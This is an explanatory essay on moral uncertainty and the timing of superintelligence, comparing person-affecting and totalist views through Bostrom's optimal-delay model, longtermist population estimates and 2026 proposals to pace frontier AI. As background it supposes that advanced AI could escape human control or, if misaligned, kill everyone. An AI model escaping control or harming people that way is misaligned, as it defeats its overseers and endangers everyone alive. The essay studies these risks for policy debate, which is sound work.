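# Whether the Value of the Far Future Swamps the Interests of People Alive Today in Decisions on the Pace of AI

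## What does it mean for one moral theory to swamp another?

Governments and AI companies must decide whether to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, by a year or more. Advanced AI could speed up medical research, and during any delay some people will die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. But many AI researchers think that such systems could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every life that might have come later. If a delay makes extinction less likely, most of those who benefit may be people who do not yet exist.

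Moral philosophers disagree about how much, if at all, possible future people count, and someone who is unsure which view is right still has to choose. One widely discussed method is to weigh each moral theory by how probable it seems and by how much difference the choice makes if the theory is true. Under this method, one theory swamps another when it decides the choice because far more is at stake if it is true, even though the person choosing has little confidence in it. A theory on which all possible future people count may do this because there could be so many of them. The philosophers Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, use "overpowers" for the same thing.

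### The decision in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that leads to the next AI systems. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow development but did not call for a stop or a pause. They also disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

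Two months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a delay of "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Developers would have to use the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He also described what people could lose by waiting. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

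Other heads of AI companies backed him, but governments were less supportive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development.

The companies have since taken some steps on their own. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is now due to start in January, or later if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its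 latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day as the announcement, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws that included a waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

These measures would cause delays of well under a year. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this effect. The 60-to-90-day waiting period delays the full automation of AI research by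 about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. All figures are medians, and the group stresses that its estimates for the waiting period are highly uncertain.

Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by many years of slowdown under an international deal. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that goes further and would outlaw superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. At the start of December 2026, a delay of a year or more is a serious proposal, but no government or major AI company has put one into effect.

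### Whose lives count

Population axiology is the part of ethics that ranks outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, ever live. Its simplest theory is totalism, also called the Total View. On totalism, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more well-being in total. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, writes this as a product:

value of an outcome = number of people who ever live × their average well-being

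The zero point of well-being is the level at which a life becomes worth living. Under totalism, one can therefore improve the world by making lives better or by adding lives that are worth living. Human extinction is a loss on both counts, because it cuts short the lives of everyone alive and prevents all the well-being that later generations would have had.

Many people find the second way of improving the world hard to accept. They see strong reasons to help a child who exists, but no moral reason to create a child simply because the child would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, in a line both papers quote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Greaves turns this into a principle of neutrality, which holds that adding a person to the world without changing anyone else's well-being makes the world neither better nor worse.

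Theories like this are called person-affecting views. The simplest counts only people who exist when the decision is made, and "person-affecting view" here means that version unless otherwise stated.

Suppose we can give the same benefit either to one living person or to each of ten people who will live in the next century. According to totalism, the second option is ten times as good as the first, but according to the person-affecting view, it does no good. Both theories still imply that extending the living person's life by a good year is valuable.

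Extinction therefore matters on the person-affecting view too. If AI killed everyone, it would kill more than eight billion people who exist now, and each of those deaths counts. So whether the view favours speed or delay depends on how the risk to living people compares with what they stand to gain, a trade-off that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled. A totalist cares no less about a living person than a person-affecting theorist does, but also counts people who might exist in the future.

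Neither of the two theories is plainly right. Totalism implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people there is a better outcome with far more people, all of whose lives are barely worth living. Other theories have problems too. Philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that no population axiology can meet all of a set of conditions that look compelling individually. Greaves and Ord conclude that any honest enquirer ought to be uncertain about population axiology.

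### Credence, choiceworthiness and stake

Being uncertain about a moral theory differs from being uncertain about the facts. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, illustrate this with a government considering a carbon tax. In their example, its members know everything the tax would do, including that it would make people alive now somewhat poorer and people in the future better off. They still do not know whether to pass it, because they do not know how to weigh one group against the other. The choice about AI has the same structure, except that nobody knows the facts either.

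Describing such a choice requires a credence for each theory. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a theory. A person with a credence of 0.1 in totalism thinks there is a 10% chance that it is true.

An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. Some theories only rank options from better to worse. Others also imply how much better one option is than another, for example that A is slightly better than B but far better than C. For these theories, choiceworthiness can be expressed as a number. A theory's stake in a decision is the difference in choiceworthiness between the options.

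MacAskill and Ord defend the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. For each option, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results. The best option has the highest sum. When the theories concern only the goodness of outcomes, as totalism does, this sum is called expected moral value.

Here is an invented example with two theories and two options.

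| | Theory 1 (credence 90%) | Theory 2 (credence 10%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Option B | 0 | 100 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit on Theory 1, while B is better than A by 100 units on Theory 2. Under this rule, someone who is 90% sure of Theory 1 should still choose B, because 10% of 100 is 10 and 90% of 1 is only 0.9. In the case of AI, A could be launching a powerful system now and B could be waiting, with a person-affecting view as Theory 1 and totalism as Theory 2. The numbers are only illustrative, and whether a person-affecting view favours launching now has to be calculated.

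Maximizing expected choiceworthiness applies the reasoning we use for ordinary risk to uncertainty about morality. A doctor might be 90% sure that a new drug works slightly better than the old one, and still refuse to prescribe it because of a 10% chance that it kills the patient.

With credences of 90% and 10%, Theory 2 prevails whenever its stake is more than nine times that of Theory 1, because the credences differ by a factor of nine. If Theory 2 favoured B by only 5 units, B would score 0.5 and A would win. A low credence reduces a theory's influence only in proportion, so a large enough stake can make up for any credence above zero. Greaves and Ord argue that population ethics produces stakes of this kind, so the rule increasingly favours totalism as the number of lives grows. They add that the rule can favour a rival theory instead when more is at stake on that theory.

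Only the difference in value between the options affects the choice. Suppose that on Theory 2 option A were worth 1,000,000 and option B 1,000,100. Both options would score 100,000 more than before, and B would still lead by 9.1. An enormous future therefore matters to the choice only to the extent that the options differ in how likely they make that future or how good they make it.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

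A reader of the table may object that a theory with a one-in-ten chance of being true should not determine what we do. This objection could mean three different things, and answering one does not answer the others. It could mean that 100 greatly overestimates what is at stake on Theory 2. It could mean that the 100 and the 1 are in different units, so nobody can say which is larger. Or the reader might accept the numbers and their units but deny that multiplying and adding is the right way to decide.

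The size of each stake is largely a factual matter. For the person-affecting view, it depends on how many living people would die during a delay because better medicine came too late, how many good years that medicine could add, and how much waiting lowers their risk of dying in a catastrophe. For totalism, it depends mainly on how much waiting lowers the chance of extinction and how many people will live if humanity survives. People who share a moral theory can still disagree widely about these figures. Amodei thinks that a year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. They disagree about how much a year would reduce the risk, and that disagreement doesn't depend on a theory of whose lives count.

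How the theories' units compare is a different sort of problem, because the theories themselves may not determine the answer. Greaves and Ord show this with totalism and averagism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. Population A has 4 people at level 50, for a total of 200, and population B has 16 people at level 25, for a total of 400. If credence is divided equally between the theories, B seems better, because its average is only 25 units lower while its total is 200 units higher. But the averages could just as well be written as 50 million and 25 million. That leaves every ranking and ratio within averagism unchanged, yet it makes A better by a wide margin.

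Multiplying every number in the first column of the table above by 1,000 likewise changes the scores, giving A 900 against B's 10. Some philosophers conclude that no comparison between theories is possible, in which case the table's last column is meaningless. Others look for something on which the theories agree, such as the value of a good year for a person who already exists, and use that to set a common scale.

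Even if the stakes are agreed and the theories share a common scale, one can reject averaging. The best-known alternative, My Favorite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one finds most probable. It selects A in the table, and would still do so if the 100 were a trillion. Another position is that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what one should do. On this view, one should follow the true theory, even with no way of knowing which theory that is. MacAskill and Ord defend averaging against My Favorite Theory, but only for cases in which the theories supply comparable numbers. Greaves and Ord also find averaging very plausible, but they have some sympathy with readers who already doubt both averaging and totalism and who see the overpowering as one more reason to give up averaging. Such readers would treat the 10 in the table as evidence against averaging rather than as a reason to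 choose B.

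## When is faster AI better for people alive today?

On the person-affecting view, the best date for launching superintelligence is the one that gives people alive today the most years of good life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) looks for that date by weighing the risk that an early launch kills everyone against the deaths that occur while people wait. He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery may kill the patient immediately, but the disease will eventually be fatal without it. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon and risk dying before the operation.

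Much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the far future, but here he deliberately leaves out future people, along with matters he calls "arcane", such as digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He suggests that the person-affecting view may be one caucus in a "moral parliament", and doesn't claim that it is the whole truth.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average living person has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average (1 divided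 by 0.0007).

Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is much lower if the medicine is less impressive. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

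The 97% figure is the risk at which launching now is no better than never launching, but hardly anyone faces that choice. If waiting makes the launch safer, living people may do much better by waiting than by accepting a risk anywhere near 97%.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model therefore lets the launch date vary. It needs four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
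- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g of its current level each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

After t years the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt). The expected remaining life-years of a person alive today, if the launch happens at time t, are

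E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that the person is still alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

To find the best date, suppose the risk now stands at P and we consider waiting slightly longer. Each year of waiting brings a chance m₀ of dying and so missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. In return, the risk falls by rP a year, and the person gets to live through the waiting time. The cost and the benefit are equal when

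m₀(1 − P) / m₁ = rP / m₁ + 1

Solving for P gives the risk at which one should stop waiting:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If today's risk is already at or below P*, immediate launch is best. If it is higher, the best delay is the time the risk takes to fall to P*:

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀ / P*)

If the risk falls by 5% of its current level each year, r is 0.0513 and P* is 0.0243 / 0.0763, or about 32%. People alive today then do best with an immediate launch if the initial risk is 20%. If it is 50%, they do best with a delay of about 8.8 years, which brings the risk down to 32% and raises their life expectancy from 700 to about 774 years. So the person-affecting view sometimes favours delay.

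The table shows the best delay for other cases. The thresholds and the 5% row come from the formula, and the other delays are Bostrom's.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at once if risk is below | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | now | 8.8 years | 18.0 years | 21.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
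| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right cell. A commenter on the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated it and got 31.4, which agrees with the formula.)

The longest delays mostly come at moderate rates of progress in safety research. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only slightly, and people die in the meantime. If it is very fast, a delay of a year or two is enough. With no progress, r is zero and the threshold goes back up to 97%, as in the choice between now and never.

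Assuming a life expectancy longer than 1,400 years after launch would barely change the best launch date. Several readers thought that figure arbitrary, and one expected that a million years would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily. But with the risk falling 5% a year, even an endless life would raise the risk below which immediate launch is best only from 32% to 33%. Once the life to be gained is very long, the best date is the one that gives people the highest chance of living to enjoy it, and making that life longer doesn't change the date. A small gain would make more difference: if superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, immediate launch would be best only below a risk of about 11%.

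### What moves the best date

The basic model counts every life-year equally, whenever it comes and whoever gets it. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the basic model gives a delay of 9.4 years.

Some people care less about a benefit the further off it is. Discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the best delay to 11.3 years, because it removes most of the value of the centuries after a successful launch but barely reduces the importance of the danger of dying soon.

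If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the delay shortens to 6.7 years. Discounting can then shorten the delay, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life to begin. Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good, but lengthens it from 10.4 to 12.5 years if the quality of life stays the same.

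Most people also seem to value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. Bostrom uses a curve based on health economics studies, in which twice as many (discounted, quality-adjusted) years are worth only about 1.67 times as much. Added to the 3% discount and the doubled quality, this lengthens the delay again, from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

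Giving extra weight to the worse off favours launching superintelligence earlier than if everyone's life-years counted equally. Old and sick people may not live long enough to benefit from a safer launch later, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed one. But the weighting would favour delay if about seventy years made a full life and further years added little, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects the seventy-year view, arguing that old age looks unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

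Safety research may also speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that, then more slowly. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause between finishing the system and launching it is about nine months. If the developers could also shorten the five years of work, it would be best for living people if the developers skipped those years entirely and then paused for 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that nobody controls the date this precisely, and that a clumsy pause could do harm, for example by moving development to less cooperative countries or by turning into a permanent ban.

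Medical progress without superintelligence would considerably weaken the case for speed. With the risk falling 5% a year, the threshold for immediate launch would drop from 32% to about 18% if ordinary research doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years. Bostrom accepts that an effective anti-ageing treatment could make the best launch date much later. One commenter objected that he models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a treatment is in the next few decades. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving bodies at low temperatures for later revival, would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but he gave no numbers. This is a real gap because the probability of other treatments affects how much living people lose by waiting.

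### Three launch dates for eight billion people

The running example is a choice between launching superintelligence now, after 1 year or after 20 years. Launching now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and each year of delay cuts the remaining risk by a twentieth. There are 8 billion people alive, each with 40 expected years left. A successful launch gives every survivor another 1,400 years on average, and a failed launch kills everyone. The unit is a life-year, one year of life at today's average quality, with no discounting and no extra weight for anyone.

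| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance of living through a successful launch | Expected life-years per person | Change for all 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 90% | 1,260 | |
| After 1 year | 9.5% | 88% | 1,237 | −1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| After 20 years | 3.6% | 58% | 834 | −3.4 × 10¹² |

The one-year delay reduces each person's life expectancy by about 23 years. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9.5% adds 7 years (0.5% of 1,400), and the year spent waiting adds about one more, but the 2.5% chance of dying before the launch subtracts about 31. A 20-year delay lowers the risk by nearly two-thirds, but almost four in ten of the people alive today die before they can benefit. On the person-affecting view, launching now is the best of the three options.

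This calculation uses Bostrom's assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which for 8 billion people means about 200 million deaths in the first year. But he also notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is only 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The constant rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it has too many people dying early, because most people alive now are young or middle-aged and won't die for decades. With a death rate of 0.8% in the first year, people would lose an average of about 2 life-years each from a one-year delay, instead of 23. The running example keeps the constant rate to match Bostrom's formula, so its figure for a one-year delay is probably much too high.

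The result also depends on how much a one-year delay reduces the risk of extinction. At a death rate of 2.5%, the delay makes living people better off if it lowers the risk from 10% to below about 7.8%. At a death rate of 0.8%, the risk only has to fall below about 9.4%. If Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two are justified, and a single year could cut the risk by a quarter, the person-affecting view would also support that delay.

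Bostrom also assumes in his models that a successful launch would benefit everyone and that a failed one would kill everyone. Some commenters doubted the first assumption because the rich might keep the new medicine for themselves. If half of humanity got 1,400 years and the other half kept their 40, the threshold for immediate launch would fall only from 32% to 31%. If only one person in a hundred benefited, it would fall to about 8%, and people alive today would on average do better to wait even in the running example. Others pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if whoever controls the AI used it to dominate everyone else for ever. The models leave such outcomes out, and including them would favour more caution. But Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case living people could tolerate a higher chance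 of misalignment.

### Whose interests, and who decides

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and says the thought of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. He objects that the paper considers only people alive today, counts their well-being but largely ignores their other preferences, and never mentions consent.

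Bostrom openly limits his analysis to living people and writes that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström anticipates this defence and calls it a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first and leaving the other half for a future that may never come. Critics in the online discussion similarly objected that some sentences, such as the one comparing superintelligence to surgery, appear without the condition "if only living people count", so readers may take them as advice. Bostrom answered that his earlier papers had worked out what follows when future people do count, and that philosophers routinely study one position at a time.

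Häggström's complaint is a fair criticism of how others may use the paper, but it is no reason to reject the calculation as an account of the person-affecting view. Someone unsure whether future people count needs to know what is at stake if future people don't count. They couldn't learn that from an estimate that included future people.

Häggström's point about consent is harder to answer. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. A commenter raised a related worry, that in Bostrom's surgery analogy a social planner orders the operation with no regard for what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can study the trade-offs without settling who ought to decide. That is true, but it doesn't answer the demand for consent, because a person could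 accept every number above and still believe that no company may risk eight billion lives without asking.

### What living people want for others

Someone who counts only living people can still count everything those people care about. Other commenters credit the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit with the objection that Bostrom's count of life-years leaves much of this out. For example, parents want their children to have happy lives, and many people want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand.

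Bostrom thinks that concern for family roughly cancels out, since an old woman may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. He suggests that AI could help people who want a world they understand by explaining things better. He sets aside the wish for humanity to survive, saying it belongs in an analysis of how to minimize the risk of extinction, which he leaves for possible future work.

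One commenter tested how much this omission matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely self-interested person would do best to launch in about 8 months. The 10% sacrifice allows a delay of 11 years and still leaves about 1,008 expected years of life. In the running example, giving up a tenth of the 1,260 years would allow a delay of about five and a half years, during which the risk would fall from 10% to 7.5%. Even a modest concern for later generations can therefore turn an immediate launch into a delay of several years.

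It is unclear whether people care that much. Another commenter doubted it, pointing to falling birth rates, the weak response to climate change and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not, when asked directly, find human extinction uniquely bad. A critic of the paper replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would think it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, however happily the last generation lived. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. Both sides could be right, since people can care somewhat about posterity and far more about themselves and their parents. The 10% in the test is an assumption, and nobody in the discussion had evidence for a particular figure.

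### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

Another commenter drew on a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die. So if the gamble is acceptable under the simple model, killing 97% of humanity to give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years should be acceptable too. Most people would find that monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble worse than the killing, because the surviving 3% could have descendants, whereas the gamble will probably leave nobody.

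Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model ignores how benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. The two cases also end differently, because the killing leaves a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else dead. This matters to anyone who objects to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

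These replies explain why one can reject the killing without rejecting the gamble. But as the commenter pointed out, the comparison doesn't depend on the figure of 97%. With an initial risk of 50% falling by 5% a year, the best launch date still carries a 32% risk, and the corresponding deal would kill nearly a third of humanity so that the rest could live longer. The replies also don't answer the last part of the objection. If only living people's life-years count, it makes no difference whether a given number of expected deaths comes from a small chance of extinction or from the certain death of a few. Extinction is then exactly as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, and the loss of humanity's future doesn't make it any worse.

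### Would the launch ever come?

The same commenter wondered whether the model would postpone the launch forever. Suppose it gives a best delay of three years. A year later, the population would still have about 40 years left on average, so the calculation might give three years again, and so on.

Within the model this can't happen, because the risk falls while people wait. After one year the risk has fallen from p₀ to p₀e^(−r), and putting the smaller number into the formula for t* makes the remaining delay exactly one year shorter. If the risk starts at 50% and the delay at 8.8 years, then after a year the risk is 47.5% and the remaining delay is 7.8 years. Births in the meantime don't change this, since the threshold depends only on the death rates and the speed of safety progress.

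Real decision-makers might still keep postponing. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. This could happen even without weakness of will. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait a few decades, by which time another group with the same preference will have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

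## How much is at stake for totalism, and does it favour delay?

For a totalist, extinction is bad almost entirely because humanity loses its future. How much a delay matters to a totalist therefore depends on how many people will live if humanity survives and how much waiting raises the chance that it does.

### How many people could there be?

The best-known estimate comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, a vast group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, he estimated, people could use each star's energy to run computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ a second or fewer. If a computer doing the work of a brain has the same experiences as a person, the supercluster has room for

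10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs about 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

Bostrom also gave a lower estimate that doesn't assume digital minds. With 10 billion biological humans around each star, each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives. Replacing digital minds with biological ones divides the number of people by 10¹⁵, but the result is still enormous because humanity would have spread to trillions of stars.

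Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the most important effects of our most important decisions lie in the far future. They compare six possible futures, using Newberry's figures.

| Future | Duration | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, digital minds | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
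| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital minds | 1 billion years | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Leaving Earth increases the number of future people the most. A biological civilization across the Solar System would have 10¹³ times as many people over its lifetime as one confined to Earth, because it would support a billion times as many per century and last 10,000 times as long. Digital minds would multiply the total for Earth by 10,000 and the total for the Milky Way by a billion.

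The million years in the first row is roughly how long a mammal species lasts. Humanity could last longer, because humans can protect themselves better than other mammals and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. But it could also die out sooner, because humans, unlike other mammals, have invented new ways of wiping themselves out.

Nobody knows which of these futures is likely, but the largest one contributes most to the expected number of future lives. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to that number, while a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. To address the worry that this figure rests on tiny chances of speculative events, they also test their argument with 10¹⁸ lives and with the 10¹⁴ in the first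 row. Even with 10¹⁴ future lives, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million people.

The running example uses a future close to that smallest one. If humanity survives the launch, 7 billion people live in each century for a million years, each for 100 years. That makes 7 × 10¹³ people and 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years. Nobody leaves Earth and there are no digital minds, so the figure depends mainly on the assumption that humanity lasts a million years.

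### Why a totalist puts safety before speed

If every second of delay costs trillions of lives, a totalist might seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. (Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay. Many later writers use it for the cost of extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out.)

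A simple model gives the same result. Suppose the future ends T years from now whatever we do, every year after a successful launch is equally good, and the years before it are worth nothing. Launching now succeeds with probability s, and waiting d years raises that to s + Δ. Waiting is better if

(s + Δ)(T − d) > sT

which means that d must be less than TΔ / (s + Δ). If T is a billion years, raising the chance of success from 90% to 91% is worth a delay of about 11 million years. If T is a million years, it is worth about 11,000.

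The number of people alive in each year does not appear in this condition. A totalist who expects 10¹³ lives per second and one who expects 10²⁹ should accept the same delay if they agree about how long the future will last. Population size matters only when we compare the totalist's stake with something else, such as the interests of people alive today.

In the running example, a totalist would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million. The delay lowers it by half a percentage point, which is over 5,000 times as much.

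| Launch | Chance that humanity survives | Expected future life-years | Gain over launching now | Change for people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 90% | 6.30 × 10¹⁵ | | |
| After 1 year | 90.5% | 6.34 × 10¹⁵ | +3.5 × 10¹³ | −1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| After 20 years | 96.4% | 6.75 × 10¹⁵ | +4.5 × 10¹⁴ | −3.4 × 10¹² |

Totalism and the person-affecting view rank the three dates in opposite orders. The totalist gain in the fourth column is about 180 times the loss to people alive today in the last column for the one-year delay, and about 130 times for the 20-year delay. Subtracting that entire loss only reduces the totalist gain from the one-year delay from 3.50 × 10¹³ to 3.48 × 10¹³. The lost time matters even less, because a year of life for 7 billion people is 7 × 10⁹ life-years.

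With no other concerns, a totalist would wait far longer than 20 years. If the risk kept falling by a twentieth of its value each year, the best date would be nearly 170 years away, when the risk would be about 0.002%.

### Other dangers during the wait

Humanity may not survive a long delay, since AI isn't the only thing that could destroy it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, separates state risks from step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, build up the longer humanity stays vulnerable to them. Step risks come with a particular event, such as the first launch of a superintelligence. Launching early increases the step risk from AI, but if the launch succeeds, the AI could protect people from state risks sooner.

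McAleese takes most of his figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. All the state risks together come to only about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, about 300 times as much. He thinks humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years if there were no other dangers.

New technologies other than AI are more worrying. Engineered pandemics and other inventions, some of them still unforeseen, carry a combined risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's estimate of 10% for AI. If these technologies arrive first, humanity has to survive them without a superintelligence's help and then face the risk from AI as well. McAleese would prefer to slow the other dangerous technologies too and speed up protective ones, though he recognizes that this would take a lot of coordination.

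We can add these risks to the running example. Suppose the 8% is spread evenly over the century and a successful superintelligence removes all other dangers. Waiting then costs humanity just under 0.09% of its chance of survival each year. If b is this background risk and r the rate at which safety research lowers the risk from AI, a totalist should launch once the latter has fallen to

P = b / (b + r)

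Here that is about 1.7%, which the risk reaches after about 35 years. The other dangers shorten the totalist's wait from nearly 170 years to 35, but both longer options in the example are still better than launching now. A one-year delay would be a mistake only if the background risk exceeded 0.55% a year, over six times the estimate.

Putting safety first also assumes that people use the delay to make AI safer. If the risk from AI stayed at 10% however long they waited, a totalist would have no reason to wait, and even a tiny background risk would favour launching immediately.

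### If the danger never ends

A million-year future requires the risk of extinction to stay very low. If the annual risk is constant, humanity's expected future in years is one divided by that risk, so a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year gives an expected future of 1,000 years.

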